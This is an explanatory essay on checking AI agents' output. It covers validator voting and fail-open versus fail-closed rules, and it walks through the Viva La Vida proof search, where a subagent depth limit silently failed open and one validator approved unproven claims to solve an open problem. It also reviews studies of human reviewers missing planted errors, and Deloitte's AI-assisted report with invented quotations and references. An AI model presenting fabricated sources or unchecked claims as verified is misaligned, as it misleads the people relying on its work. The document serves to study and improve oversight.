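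A warning leaves the last check to the user, so it has to be specific. A councillor can act on "this cost may cover two years, see page 12 of the accounts", but not on "AI can make mistakes". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that AI products urge users to double-check results but give them almost no means of doing so.

### When validators disagree

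Suppose three validators each accept 30% of wrong drafts and reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. The developer can require one approval, a majority or unanimity.

| Approvals required | Wrong drafts accepted | Good drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Shared errors make the results of the three rules more similar, but unanimity remains the strictest. It suits content that could do serious harm, provided someone can deal with the good drafts it rejects.

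Counting votes makes less sense when the validators check different things. If one validator finds that the report contradicts the accounts, approvals from two others that checked its grammar and format don't justify delivering it. The developer can instead let some validators block a draft on their own and treat the others' objections as advice.

### When a validator gives no verdict

Validators also crash, time out or return text that the program can't interpret. When a check doesn't work, a system that fails open releases the content anyway, and one that fails closed holds it back.

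Failing open keeps a service running but removes the protection, often without anyone noticing. Failing closed keeps unchecked content from the user, but a minor technical fault can stop everything. If each of three validators independently fails to respond 5% of the time, 14% of drafts will be missing at least one verdict. Retrying each failed validator once would reduce this to under 1%, but only if the failures are random.

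*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) gives an example of each kind of failure. Its system let agents create further agents up to five levels deep. This limit held when GPT-5.4 ran the main agent, but the system reached a depth of eight with Claude Opus 4.7 and 108 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The limit failed open with those two models, and nothing in the output showed it, while the system's validators failed closed.

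### The Viva La Vida proof search

The system was searching for a proof in coding theory. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find the largest share of erased bits that a code can tolerate. Mathematicians knew only that the answer lay between 3/5 and 2/3. Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, with a different model writing the proofs each time. The three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total.

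A coordinator first checked whether a proof attempt was presented as complete. If it was, the attempt went to three validators, which used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system accepted a proof only if all three approved it, and it recorded any error or unreadable response as "not approved".

Twelve of the 37 attempts reached the validators, and none passed. But in 10 of those 12, the Claude validator had given no verdict. The program could not read eight of its responses, and the other two were connection errors. No proof could have passed in those cases. The stored results looked the same as real rejections, and the runs finished normally, so the operators had no sign of a fault.

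The fault probably didn't change any of the 12 outcomes. The GPT validator returned a verdict on every attempt and approved none, so the unanimity rule would have blocked all 12 even if the Claude validator had worked. But the fault would also have blocked a correct proof.

Requiring unanimity also helped by keeping the system from announcing three times that it had solved an open problem. The Gemini validator approved three attempts that claimed the answer was 2/3, and the GPT validator rejected all three. No expert has judged these attempts, but Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem.

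Only two of the 12 attempts had a Claude verdict, so at least one of the three that Gemini approved had none. If the program had failed open, counting errors as approvals, and had required only a majority, it would have accepted that attempt by two votes to one.

The researchers suggest recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alerting the operator at once. The program could then run the validator again, use a different one or refer the proof to a person, without having to accept an unchecked proof.

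Rejected work also influenced later attempts. An extraction agent searched every proof attempt and review for statements that came with a justification, and saved them in a library for later agents. Of the 93 statements it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One of these derives a cost of 3/7 from an equation. The arithmetic is right, but a reviewer wrote it while criticizing a failed proof, and the library entry doesn't include that context.

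The agent that searched the library cited at least one of these 24 statements in 174 of its 1,469 answers. Almost all of those answers went to the run in which GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs. None of that run's own attempts had reached the validators, so the statements must have come from the other runs. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the statements misled anyone.

Repairing the Claude validator would not have solved this problem, because the GPT validator's rejections alone meant that every review in the library would still have criticised a failed proof. The researchers propose either saving nothing from reviews or labelling each saved statement with the argument it was meant to refute.

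### Limits on revision and text shown early

A rule that sends drafts back for revision needs a limit on the number of revisions, and it must specify what happens to a draft that reaches it. The Viva La Vida program stops after a set number of attempts and returns the last proof, whether or not the validators approved it. Another program that treated every returned proof as accepted would therefore release rejected ones. The night-bus team could instead allow two revisions and then send the draft and the remaining objections to a council officer.

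If a chat service displays a reply while the model is still generating it, no release rule can withhold the sentences the user has already read. Many agents don't need to display text before it is complete. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of the 53 who answered a question on speed, 66% could allow at least several minutes for a response, which leaves time to check a complete draft. Voice agents don't have that time because they must reply at the speed of conversation.

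### What a person sees before approving

When a program refers a draft to a person, it needs a rule for what happens if that person doesn't answer. If a council officer has 24 hours to object and the program treats silence as consent, a draft can go out without any person having checked it. Microsoft's Agent Framework can pause a workflow until an answer arrives, but the person may still approve the draft without reading it carefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

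A better display of an agent's work might help people judge its answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that shows an agent's plan, its actions and screenshots of the websites it visited. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They could search the web and had about five minutes per answer. They saw the usual record for half of the answers, and for the others a version that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

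| | Usual record | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the paper's reported averages. With either display, participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The improved display raised accuracy only because participants no longer rejected two correct answers.

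It also made them more confident in their mistakes. One reason may be that it gave a green check mark to every requirement the agent had recorded as complete, without testing whether the record was correct.

### How well people catch errors

People need to know what to look for, as well as having the evidence available. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's program contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

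Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of these failures. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognized what that evidence meant in 30, and went on to fix the defect in 26. In the other two successful cases, they found the defect in some other way.

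One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. An approver who receives that test with the program has a much easier job than one who has to think of it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. More time may have helped, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because fixing a defect also took time. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first programs performed. Practice with feedback may have helped, but participants may also have become suspicious of the tasks.

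People miss many errors in human writing too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes three trials in which researchers planted errors in manuscripts and gave them to scientific reviewers. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two of the eight errors. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten serious errors, and 68% did not notice that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, and short training courses helped only a little.

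Better generators may make the reviewer's job harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so checking can take more effort as the output improves. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who rely on automation lose practice in the skills they need to check it.

These figures may not apply to a specialist checking important work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight is either theoretical or based on artificial tasks. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said they would have checked more carefully if more had been at stake. Even so, a developer should test reviewers on drafts known to be wrong before assuming that they will catch nearly every error.

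### Human checking in deployed systems

Despite these weaknesses, developers rely heavily on people. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents used people to evaluate their agents, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so the true share could be about 15 points higher or lower. Respondents could choose several methods, and the figure includes checks during development, so it does not mean that a person approved every output in 74% of systems.

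Developers also kept runs short. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew largely on the researchers' professional networks, so practice may differ elsewhere and may have changed since.

The researchers' interviews with 20 teams show more clearly how people and validators work together. Every team that used a model judge combined it with human review. In the arrangement they describe, the judge scores its confidence in each response, and the program refers low-confidence cases to experts. Experts also check a random sample of the high-confidence cases so they can find errors the judge missed.

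### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte delivered its report in July 2025, and the department published it. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), the report contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, found the errors and alerted the press. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

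Someone should have opened each cited source and compared it with the report. A reviewer would not have needed an opinion on welfare policy to search the judgment for the quotation and see that it was invented, or to search for the papers and find nothing.

Broken links in the footnotes had hinted that the references needed attention. On 1 July, three days before delivery, DEWR e-mailed Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" that included them. Because they were listed as formatting issues, someone could repair or remove a link without checking whether the source existed. A broken link doesn't prove that a source is invented, and these may not have been the false references. The e-mail's timetable allowed one day for the department's comments and one for Deloitte to deal with edits and formatting before delivery. It didn't mention checking the sources, though Deloitte could have planned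 that separately.

In a letter to the department that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the corrected report disclosed the use of a "tool chain" based on GPT-4o. That term could describe several agents or a single model with surrounding software, so the case is not evidence about multi-agent systems in particular. A second agent that only reread the draft would have been no better at finding the invented sources.

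Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings (Fortune, 2025), but DEWR wrote that the errors risked undermining the report's substance and credibility. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

A review process doesn't guarantee a better result. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a US bankruptcy court for a filing that contained AI-generated errors. The firm admitted that its standard review had missed them, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. Two months later, the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organizations said it made untrue claims about those organizations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

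### Whether human judgment can be removed

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that an AI system that serves human purposes will always need human judgment. Their argument starts from the fact that a monitor that reads only the system's own record must give the same verdict on two runs that leave identical records. For example, a reference to a real paper and a reference to an invented one can look exactly alike in a report, so a monitor that reads only the report can't classify both correctly, and adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help.

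This proves that the monitor needs information from outside the record, but that information doesn't have to come from a person. A program that searched a database of court judgments could have caught Deloitte's false quotation. Li and colleagues accept this and base their case for human judgment on a second step. Someone has to set the goal against which the system's work is judged, and only people or institutions have the authority to set or change it. A model can suggest that the night-bus report give more weight to night-shift workers than to savings, but the council has to decide whether to adopt that priority.

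Responsibility also stays with the institution. Li and colleagues cite the case of a passenger who relied on a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument.

The second step is convincing for a system that works for a council, but it is nearly true by definition. Li and colleagues consider only systems whose goals a person or institution has authorized, so their premise already includes human authority. The argument also doesn't show that people judge individual reports better than models do, or that anyone has to read every report.

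People can therefore apply their judgment at a different point in the process. Li and colleagues accept that, when a program can check every output completely, people can set the criteria and review the program in advance. When it can't, people can audit a sample. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that handing verification to AI only postpones the human check, because someone must verify the verifier and a person remains accountable. But a person can be accountable for the criteria, error rates and sample size without approving each output.

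Sampling also gives reviewers more time for each case. Suppose a service produces 600 reports a week and an officer has ten hours to check them. The officer can spend one minute on every report or ten minutes on each of 60 chosen at random. If 5% of the reports contain the same kind of fault, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty report (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the officer misses the fault half the time, the chance of finding it at least once is 78%.

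But the other 540 reports go out without human review, and a council might act on a wrong one before the audit finds the mistake. Audits are therefore best suited to mistakes that people can correct later. If a report could lead to an irreversible decision, someone should check it before release.

Long runs raise the further problem of how often to check. Li and colleagues calculate the largest number of steps between checks as

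L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

where p is the chance that each step is right if the earlier ones were, and τ is the required chance that the whole stretch is right. If each step is right 95% of the time, a target of 50% allows 13 steps between checks, but a target of 90% allows only two.

In their example, a run of 100 steps has a check every 13 steps and one at the end. If each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it and introduces no new ones, the risk that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. Participants in the Magentic-UI experiment recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%. If the checks corrected errors at that rate, the same formula would give an upper limit of 87%.
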